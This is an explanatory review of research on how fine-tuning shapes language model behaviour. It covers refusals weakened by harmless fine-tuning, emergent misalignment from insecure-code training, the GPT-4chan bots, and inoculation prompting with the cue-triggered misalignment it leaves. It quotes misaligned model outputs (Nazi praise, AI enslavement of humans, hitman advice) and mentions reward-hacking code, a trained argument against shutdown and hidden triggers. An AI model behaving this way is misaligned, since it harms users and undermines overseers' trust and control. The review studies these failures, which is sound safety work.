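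LIMA-style tuning made the model slightly better at maths and truthfulness, but also more toxic and harmful than the base model. This is probably because the tuning, like InstructGPT's, taught the model to give good answers but not when to refuse. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't make a model safer unless its examples or rewards include safe behaviour.

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from reasoning tasks. The new final layer gave Llama 2 7B only about half of the chat version's improvement in maths. In one example, the modified model set out a sum in the chat model's orderly style but added the numbers wrongly. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that about 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of style and format, while reasoning kept improving with more data. Someone skimming the well-formatted answers could think the model had learned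 the task, even when the answers were wrong.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates the claim in terms of how much information it takes to get good performance from a model, measured by the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to the task. For maths, translation and following instructions, pretraining made strong performance possible, but getting it could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After later training, less than a kilobyte could be enough, about the length of a long paragraph. On this account, later training matters a great deal even if the ability was already there, because it allows a short prompt to elicit that ability. The study did not test harmful behaviour, but InstructGPT's response to a request for bias suggests that later training can make harmful behaviour easier to elicit too.

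For safety, the hypothesis holds up fairly well, at least when the harmful request is plain. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and that the new final layer removed nearly all of that difference. A safeguard that depends so much on how an answer begins may be easy to lose. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised it.

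## How much fine-tuning does it take to change what a model writes?

A few dozen examples can change how a large base model answers questions, probably because the model already learned the desired style in pretraining. But the change may apply only to the subjects in the examples, and later training on unrelated data can undo it.

### What fine-tuning does to the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining. For each token of an example answer, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave it and computes a loss:

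loss = −ln P(token | text so far)

The loss is about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, then repeats this with more examples.

To produce probabilities, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores so that the results sum to 1. Lowering the loss pushes each token's score up or down in proportion to

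(1 if it is the example's token, otherwise 0) − its current probability

A training token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1 on its score, while one at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Training therefore mostly affects tokens the model did not expect. If repeated pushes raise the unlikely token's score by 5 relative to the others, its odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.6.

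The program can change these scores only by changing the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights for every text. Training on one question therefore also changes the answers to others. This is useful when a good habit spreads, but it can also weaken a safeguard.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, start from a standard way to split up the average loss:

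average loss = unpredictability of the examples + gap between the model and the examples

The gap here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The examples are fixed, so training can shrink only the gap, and a model that closed it completely would write just like the examples. Training can also make a model imitate the examples where it shouldn't. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice science questions, and some of the models then answered quite different questions with a single letter.

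### Low-rank adapters

Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so people often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. The adapter leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones, as *How Low Can You Go* (2026) sets out:

new matrix = W + s × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and s is a fixed scale. Training changes only the r × (d + k) numbers in B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training.

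The adapter is small because it can make only simple changes. Every row of B × A is a mixture of the same r rows of A, so an adapter of rank 16 has 16 patterns to combine. Such simple changes are often enough. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an adapter for GPT-3 with 37.7 million weights, about 0.02% of the model's 175 billion. This adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning at writing database queries and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

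Other comparisons favour full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes one in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 on Llama 2 7B did worse than full fine-tuning at both instruction tuning and continued pretraining. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. Learning to follow instructions seems to take a simpler change than absorbing a large body of new text, which fits the view that much of instruction tuning is about format and style. Adapters also shift a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, according to work cited in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026).

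### Eighty texts against toxicity

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tested whether a very small dataset could improve GPT-3's answers to sensitive questions. They chose eight topics and wrote down a position on each, such as opposing violence or treating beauty as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and the other ten were on topics the model had handled badly. The answers totaled at most about 27,000 words.

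Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on these texts. They also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model then answered 40 new questions three times. The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of these questions.

On Perspective API's scores, the models trained on the 80 texts were less toxic than the base models at every size, and the control models were in between. The largest base model had the highest average toxicity of any size, but after training on the 80 texts it had the lowest. Solaiman and Dennison show these scores only in charts, but they give figures for how well the largest model's answers matched their positions. Human raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5:

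| Topic | Base model | After 80 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average rose from 2.9 to 3.9. For example, when someone asked how to treat cancer, the base model recommended a diet and cast doubt on oncologists, while the fine-tuned model said to see a doctor and listed the usual treatments. The training did little harm to other abilities. On 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, the largest model's scores fell by at most about two percentage points, and several rose slightly.

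It is less clear that the stated values caused the change. The 80 texts were calm, factual answers to questions, and the test also used questions. The control passages did not answer questions, so the control models could not learn the format from them. Eighty equally calm answers on neutral subjects would have been a better control, and they might have worked nearly as well, since 70 of the 80 texts already covered broad subjects. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model was drawing on similar text from its pretraining. If so, that would explain why so few examples were enough, and the result would not show that 80 texts can teach a model something new.

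### A model trained on a hostile forum

In June 2022, the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes how he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion weights, on a public dataset of more than 134 million posts. The posts came from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum where racist and misogynist abuse is normal. Kilcher then used the model to run several accounts on the same board, which made about 30,000 posts in a few days. Other users eventually worked out that the accounts were bots.

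A prompt can also make a base model write like this, but GPT-4chan did so without being prompted to. One person reported that it answered "hi" with a rant about illegal immigrants. The GPT-2 model that extremism researchers had fine-tuned on killers' manifestos also kept much the same tone whatever the prompt.

GPT-4chan is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning it takes to make a model hostile. Kilcher used a huge dataset, and Vee reports no test of a smaller one. The bots passed for people, but that is also weak evidence of the quality of their writing, because the board's users expected abusive, disjointed posts from strangers.

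The model also did surprisingly well on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions testing whether models answer truthfully, and scored higher than several well-known and less offensive models. Kilcher took this as evidence that the benchmark is poor, and Vee finds the point compelling. TruthfulQA's questions often invite a popular misconception, so a model that has learned to distrust everything may score well by rejecting the premise, but its distrust would be much less helpful when the premise was true.

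Kilcher called the experiment "a prank and light-hearted trolling". Critics objected that the bots had deceived the forum's users and that anyone could download the model to produce abuse elsewhere. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, restricted access to it. Percy Liang, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but that there were none for deploying GPT-4chan. Liang's statement condemning the deployment had 360 signatures by July 5.

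Vee asks whether the people who collected the posts, built the base model and hosted the files are also partly responsible, since Kilcher relied on all of them. That is a reasonable question about open research in general. But the critics seem right about the release itself, because Kilcher could have criticized TruthfulQA by publishing only the scores.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Kilcher wanted a hostile model, but developers who fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on harmless data can lose its safeguards without meaning to. In the most recent large study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.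 The most compliant version went along with 92% of harmful requests, compared with 24% for the model it came from.

Fine-tuning on general instruction-following examples usually weakened refusals, whereas fine-tuning on a narrow task such as school maths mostly did not. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the compliance rate by up to 26 points, so a reassuring test result from one run is weak evidence about the next.

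Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original chat model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, however, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

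The fine-tuned models therefore still represent a request as harmful, but that representation has less effect on their answers. A probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Even so, the result fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer.

It also suggests that the damage should be easy to repair, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it was. Training on a few safety examples restored refusals in models that had lost them. Even without further training, starting the reply with a fixed refusal-like phrase could halve the rate of unsafe answers.

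Some reported losses of safety are measurement errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a classifier to score Qwen 3 4B's answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. It rated 27% of the answers harmful before fine-tuning, 8% after training on maths problems and 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The 49% figure is misleading because many of the answers were the stray single letters mentioned above, which the classifier often marked as unsafe. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B became safer on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

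Models that people share online show smaller and more mixed effects. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight public relatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with the original. The relatives' safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, but individual models ranged from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The lowest score came from the plain base model, which never had the safeguards, and excluding it reduces the average drop to 3.1 points. Four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no average drop. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages are not good estimates for shared models in general.

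### Why some habits spread to new subjects

The fine-tuned GPT-3 models gave better answers even on topics that their 80 texts did not cover. Trained habits often don't generalize like this. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (July 2026) tested what determines whether a habit generalizes. They used a habit that is easy to count, putting the final answer in a box.

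After Qwen3 4B was fine-tuned on maths problems with boxed answers, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects, such as gift ideas, so it had mostly learned to box only maths answers. The rate on other subjects rose to 94.5% when each answer in the training data began with a first-person sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box.

The likely reason is that the model learns to write the sentence in its own answers, and then the most consistent continuation is to do what the sentence says. When de la Fuente and Conmy excluded the boxed answers from the loss, the rate was still 97.4%. The model could already box an answer and only had to learn to write that it would.

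An irrelevant sentence also helped a lot. When each training answer instead began by saying that the question was one of a larger set of problems, the model boxed 62.5% of answers on other subjects. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. Perhaps the sentence made any question look like part of a maths worksheet, but other irrelevant sentences also raised the rate, to between 21.5% and 44.5%. Much of the rise from 10.3% to 94.5% may therefore come from starting every training answer with the same sentence, whatever it says. The sentence about boxes also states a rule without giving a reason for it.

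Qwen3.5 4B showed more concern for animals on new questions when its training answers explained why animal suffering matters than when they gave similar advice for ordinary practical reasons. It still answered programming questions normally. In a second test, explicit reasons strengthened a trained tendency to argue against being shut down. Harmful habits learned in fine-tuning can also spread to unrelated subjects, sometimes even when the training answers give no reasons.

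### Do models drift back?

Ji and colleagues argue that models have a built-in tendency to return to their pretraining, which they call elasticity. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and new training should likewise disturb what the model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. In their theorem, if the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

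The theorem treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, with each weighted by its size. In practice, models train on data in sequence, and recent examples can have far more influence than their share of the data would give them. Otherwise, fine-tuning on 80 texts could hardly have changed GPT-3.

To test the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, saving a copy of each model after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones (forward) and later copies on answers from earlier ones (backward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward.

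The paper concludes that going backward is easier, but the loss alone can't show this. The loss depends on how unpredictable the examples are as well as how far the model is from matching them, and the two directions used different examples. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even without any pull toward pretraining.

In the other, more convincing test, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the new examples trained bad behaviour directly, so the models may have been learning from the latest data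 rather than reverting to earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test the effect across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

Continuing with unrelated, harmless data is a fairer test, which de la Fuente and Conmy ran on a version of Qwen3 32B. Other researchers had trained this model on answers reflecting a philosophy of impermanence, which made it much less likely to choose self-interested harm in simulated scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained it further on its own answers to ordinary questions. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement. A version also midtrained on specially written documents before the fine-tuning lost only 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the model did move back toward its earlier behaviour even though nothing in the new data opposed the philosophy.

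The order of training also mattered. The philosophy training had lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions, because another model had written the training answers. Mixing in some of Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions from the start avoided most of that loss and kept the new behaviour. Adding them afterward also restored the score, but gradually removed the new behaviour.

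There is some evidence for drift, but a general pull toward pretraining doesn't explain why general instruction data weakens refusals so much more than maths problems do. It also fits poorly with Guo and colleagues' repairs, in which a few safety examples quickly moved models away from their pretraining again.

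## Why can narrow fine-tuning make a model hostile on unrelated subjects?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and still disagree about its cause. Part of the reason seems to be that a model can often learn to behave badly in general more easily than on one subject only.

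### Insecure code and eight questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

They then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training.

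Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model, and none of them became misaligned in a similar way. The first kind learned from secure code, which shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself to cause the effect. The second kind learned to comply with harmful requests but didn't volunteer harm when asked innocent questions, while the insecure-code models mostly still refused harmful requests. Lost refusals therefore don't explain the effect. The third kind learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code alone is therefore not enough either, and Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intention.

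The training data doesn't need to contain anything openly harmful. In another test, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and then removed the instruction from the data. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and GPT-4o models trained on them also gave misaligned answers. The bad behaviour evidently spreads to new subjects more easily than to new formats. The models trained on numbers gave misaligned answers mainly when the questions had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code models became more misaligned when they had to answer as a Python string, including some that had seemed unaffected.

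### The same test on a base model

All of these models were already instruction-tuned, which might have caused the effect by teaching them a sharp distinction between good and bad assistants. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same code.

The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, including the one about ruling the world, so the usual test didn't work. Betley and colleagues therefore put each question inside a task to write part of a website with Flask, a Python tool. The model could then answer in words within the code.

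When asked what it would do as ruler, the model might list harmless things and include a command that deletes files. The judge rated such answers coherent and misaligned, although the model was only doing what it had learned in training. Betley and colleagues therefore raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something worse than bad code.

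Qwen2.5-Coder base models trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while those trained on secure code did not. Emergent misalignment therefore does not require instruction tuning. However, Qwen2.5-Coder, like other recent base models, may not be a pure predictor of ordinary text.

The base models also had a higher rate than the instruction-tuned models in the Flask test, but Betley and colleagues urge caution about this difference because bad code is hard to separate from bad intentions when the answer is code. One answer, a script that displayed the words "join my cult", counts as both. They also want to see the comparison repeated with other models and contexts. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives the cutoff of 95 only for base models, so the two groups' answers may have been filtered differently.

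### A character, an intention or an easy solution

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned in pretraining. They showed that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers in the same subjects did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the ordinary one.

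They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most and tested each by activation steering. One of the features with the strongest effects was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they called it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

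On this account, a nasty character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the bad car advice. It also changes what the model says about marriage or money. This is the many-writers view applied to fine-tuning, and the steering results are good evidence that the feature is part of the cause. It is not the whole cause, because steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

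Betley and colleagues favor the explanation that the model infers a malicious intention behind the training answers and applies it elsewhere. This is compatible with the persona account, because an apparent intention could make one character fit the data better than another. The main evidence is that training on the same insecure code did no obvious harm when the user in the training examples had asked for it.

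That evidence now looks weaker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and then asked the eight questions as part of a request for class materials. 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when the questions were asked normally. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. The innocent reason in the training data therefore limited where the bad behaviour appeared but didn't prevent the model from learning it. Only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the same test, so the result may depend on the model.

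Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Intention doesn't easily explain this result either, since the upvoted answers were presumably well meant. Part of the effect may be the ordinary loss of safeguards that comes with harmless fine-tuning.

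Another possible explanation is that training favors a broad change in the model over a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change is more stable and achieves a lower loss. This is plausible because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn when to give it, whereas a model that gives bad advice about everything does not. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell. They also varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice, but no variation greatly reduced broad misalignment without making the model learn the advice less well.

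Broad changes can't always be easier, though. When de la Fuente and Conmy taught Qwen3 4B to put answers to maths problems in a box, the model rarely boxed its answers on other subjects. A good explanation of why hostility can spread to unrelated subjects also has to account for why boxing mostly didn't.

One possibility is that a habit spreads to questions that the model represents in a similar way to the training questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with 822 real user prompts and 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal state for each prompt was from its average state for the training prompts:

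distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues used the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation. But they also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, and this cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

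Li and colleagues consider this a rebuttal of the persona account. When they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, the harm did not depend on distance, so they conclude that fine-tuning must do something different. This is a good argument against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a character that appears only in contexts resembling the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

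Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets cause the same internal change. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Of the five attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to misalignment in each copy, three were the same in all copies. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing the outputs of random heads had little effect.

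However, all three of those datasets consist of advice. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found that the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even made it more misaligned. Emergent misalignment probably has a shared mechanism across similar datasets, but not across all datasets.

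### What would separate the explanations

Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can test them against each other. A better experiment would use one model and separately vary the stated reason for the bad answers, their format, and how much they differ from the test questions, while measuring the toxic-persona feature.

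If the apparent intention is the cause, changing only the stated reason should change the answers to all test questions, however closely they resemble the training data. The 7.1% result is evidence against a strong version of this explanation. If the cause is that broad changes are easier to learn than narrow ones, the same measures of ease and distance from the training data should also predict how far harmless habits, such as boxing answers, spread. A training method that made the narrow change equally easy to learn should then remove the broad harm.

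If the persona account is right, blocking the toxic-persona feature during training should stop bad behaviour from spreading to unrelated subjects while still letting the model learn the narrow task, and datasets that strengthen the same features should produce the same mix of bad behaviours. Subtracting the feature after training, as Wang and colleagues did, is a weaker test because it could also suppress harmful answers that had some other cause.

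On the evidence so far, fine-tuning probably makes the model more likely to act as some bad character it had already learned, mostly in contexts that resemble the training data. The apparent intention behind the examples also seems to affect which character it is.

### Equal rates, different behaviours

Most of these studies report a single misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues object that such rates are usually based on eight to about fifty questions, change with the judge and the cutoff, and can include failures caused by a loss of ability rather than bad behaviour. A rate measured only after fine-tuning also includes any bad behaviour the model already had.

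The EMERGE benchmark, published in November 2026, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It compares each model before and after fine-tuning and leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 training datasets, it has a control dataset with the same prompts but good answers. Separate tests check whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's general abilities.

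Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of the 13 datasets, producing 104 models. They scored the increase in each behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. On average, Ministral 3 14B got much worse (0.565), while Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed (0.001). The Qwen result may not show that the model is safer, because the low-rank adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral also lost more than six percentage points on the ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lower competence.

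The eight questions used by Betley and colleagues were a good measure of the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a much worse measure of which behaviours had changed. When two fine-tuned models had the same rate on these questions, their scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. Random variation in the test items would account for only about 0.07.

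This happens because a model can reach the same total in many ways. One model might have become deceptive and another abusive, and a question about ruling the world is much more likely to reveal the abusive one. The rate on the eight questions explained 76% of the variation in abusive content but only 28% of the variation in deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero, even though discrimination increased by 0.18. Training on wrong maths answers also gave zero, although deception increased by 0.31.

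Some of these scores make the effect look larger than it is. The models already gave deceptive answers in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, which limited how much the rate could rise. Gemma 4 31B's deception score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 13 to 23 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

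EMERGE also defines misalignment more broadly than some earlier work. Wang and colleagues counted only answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model that learned to get maths wrong and now also gets history wrong would score worse on EMERGE's hallucination test without being hostile. EMERGE's scores for abusive content and hostility to humanity are therefore more informative about hostile text than its average score.

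### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Some training data teaches a model something harmful along with something useful. In October 2025, two groups published papers proposing the same remedy, called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the harmful behaviour during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Adding an instruction to be hostile to the training prompts should help keep hostility from spreading to unrelated subjects, because fine-tuning has little effect on tokens the model already expects. The instruction makes hostile words likely before training starts, so the model has less to learn from them and may learn to be hostile only when asked.

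Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on hostile text with a base model, Qwen 2 7B. They trained it on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. With four of the five instructions they tried, the resulting model was less abusive and slightly more persuasive than one trained normally and then told to behave well. Strongly worded requests for abuse worked better than mild ones.

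In another test, researchers trained the same base model on programs that cheated by passing only the test the model could see. With two of four instructions, the model then wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every example cheated. It probably still learned the format of a good answer from the examples.

The other group's paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applied the method to emergent misalignment. Describing each model as a malicious, evil assistant during training almost completely removed the broad misalignment caused by three narrow datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks.

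The method can depend on small details of wording. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on data that taught it to agree with users, an instruction to "behave" as if the user was right worked much better than one to "respond" as if the user was right. They recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In four sets of experiments, the strength of this effect had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 with how well the instruction worked in training. This rule could not guide the choice for the cheating test on the base model, because none of the instructions made the model cheat before training.

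If asking for a behaviour weakens what the model learns, asking for the opposite should strengthen it. This idea is called window shifting. Researchers tested it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 500 answers at a time and measuring how the length of its answers changed. The results roughly followed

new length ÷ old length = √(length of training answers ÷ length the training prompt normally produces)

Suppose a model is trained on answers that are 100 words long. Its answers become about half as long if the training prompt would normally produce 400 words, and about twice as long if the prompt would normally produce 25. An appendix to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues describes a similar case, in which asking for more of a trait than the examples contained made the model show less of it than before.

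Window shifting is less useful than this suggests. Training against the prompt also made GPT-4.1 less responsive to instructions about length. The shortest answers the researchers could get with window shifting were 19.0% shorter than the original model's, compared with 20.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a second experiment, which trained GPT-4.1 not to cheat on programming tasks, the choice of training prompt made little difference.

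### Remedies that leave a trigger

Inoculation prompting relies on the model behaving differently when the instruction is absent, so the harmful behaviour may return when someone writes something similar to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues asked questions both normally and with a cue related to the training data, and found that inoculation prompting and other remedies have this weakness.

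| Remedy | Model | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing 20% insecure code with harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Giving an innocent reason for the code | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Inoculation against a Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

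The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be ordinary. In the experiments with mixed data and with later training on harmless chats, the cue was a request to answer as a Python string. In a separate test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered the usual questions safely, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

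The Hitler persona came from a dataset of 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format of the 90 answers. Inoculation added an instruction during training that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that instruction at test time, seven of ten inoculated models gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying brought the persona back. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer prompts that triggered the persona.

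*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why such different instructions can work as triggers. The prompts that brought back the most bad behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. Similarity between these states predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did. An instruction and its opposite share a subject and most of their words, so a model may well represent them similarly.

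These remedies still help. Training on 10,000 harmless chats left very little misalignment even with the cue. Inoculation left fewer triggers when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's. In that test, which used deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, only the exact training instruction brought misalignment back, at a rate of 11.6% instead of 21.6%. But a developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions can't tell whether it has been repaired or still has a trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which describes inoculation prompting as the leading defence, therefore tests its models with and without the training instruction.

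The same problem affects some reports of quick repairs. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code, but they didn't test the result with cues from the original training. Rao and colleagues at first thought training could make a model permanently resistant to becoming misaligned again, but the apparent resistance came mostly from differences in the length of the training answers. After removing those differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

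### In-context examples without fine-tuning

In-context examples can cause the same spread to unrelated subjects in some models, without changing their weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice in a prompt and then asked 64 other questions. They presented the advice either as earlier answers for the model to imitate or as documents for it to consult.

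Less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were misaligned when it was given the advice as documents. With the same advice given as examples, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The gap remained on 35 questions unrelated to money or danger, where examples of bad financial advice led to 28.6% misaligned answers, compared with 1.1% for documents. For instance, the model's advice to someone who felt isolated after moving abroad was to cut off their social support.

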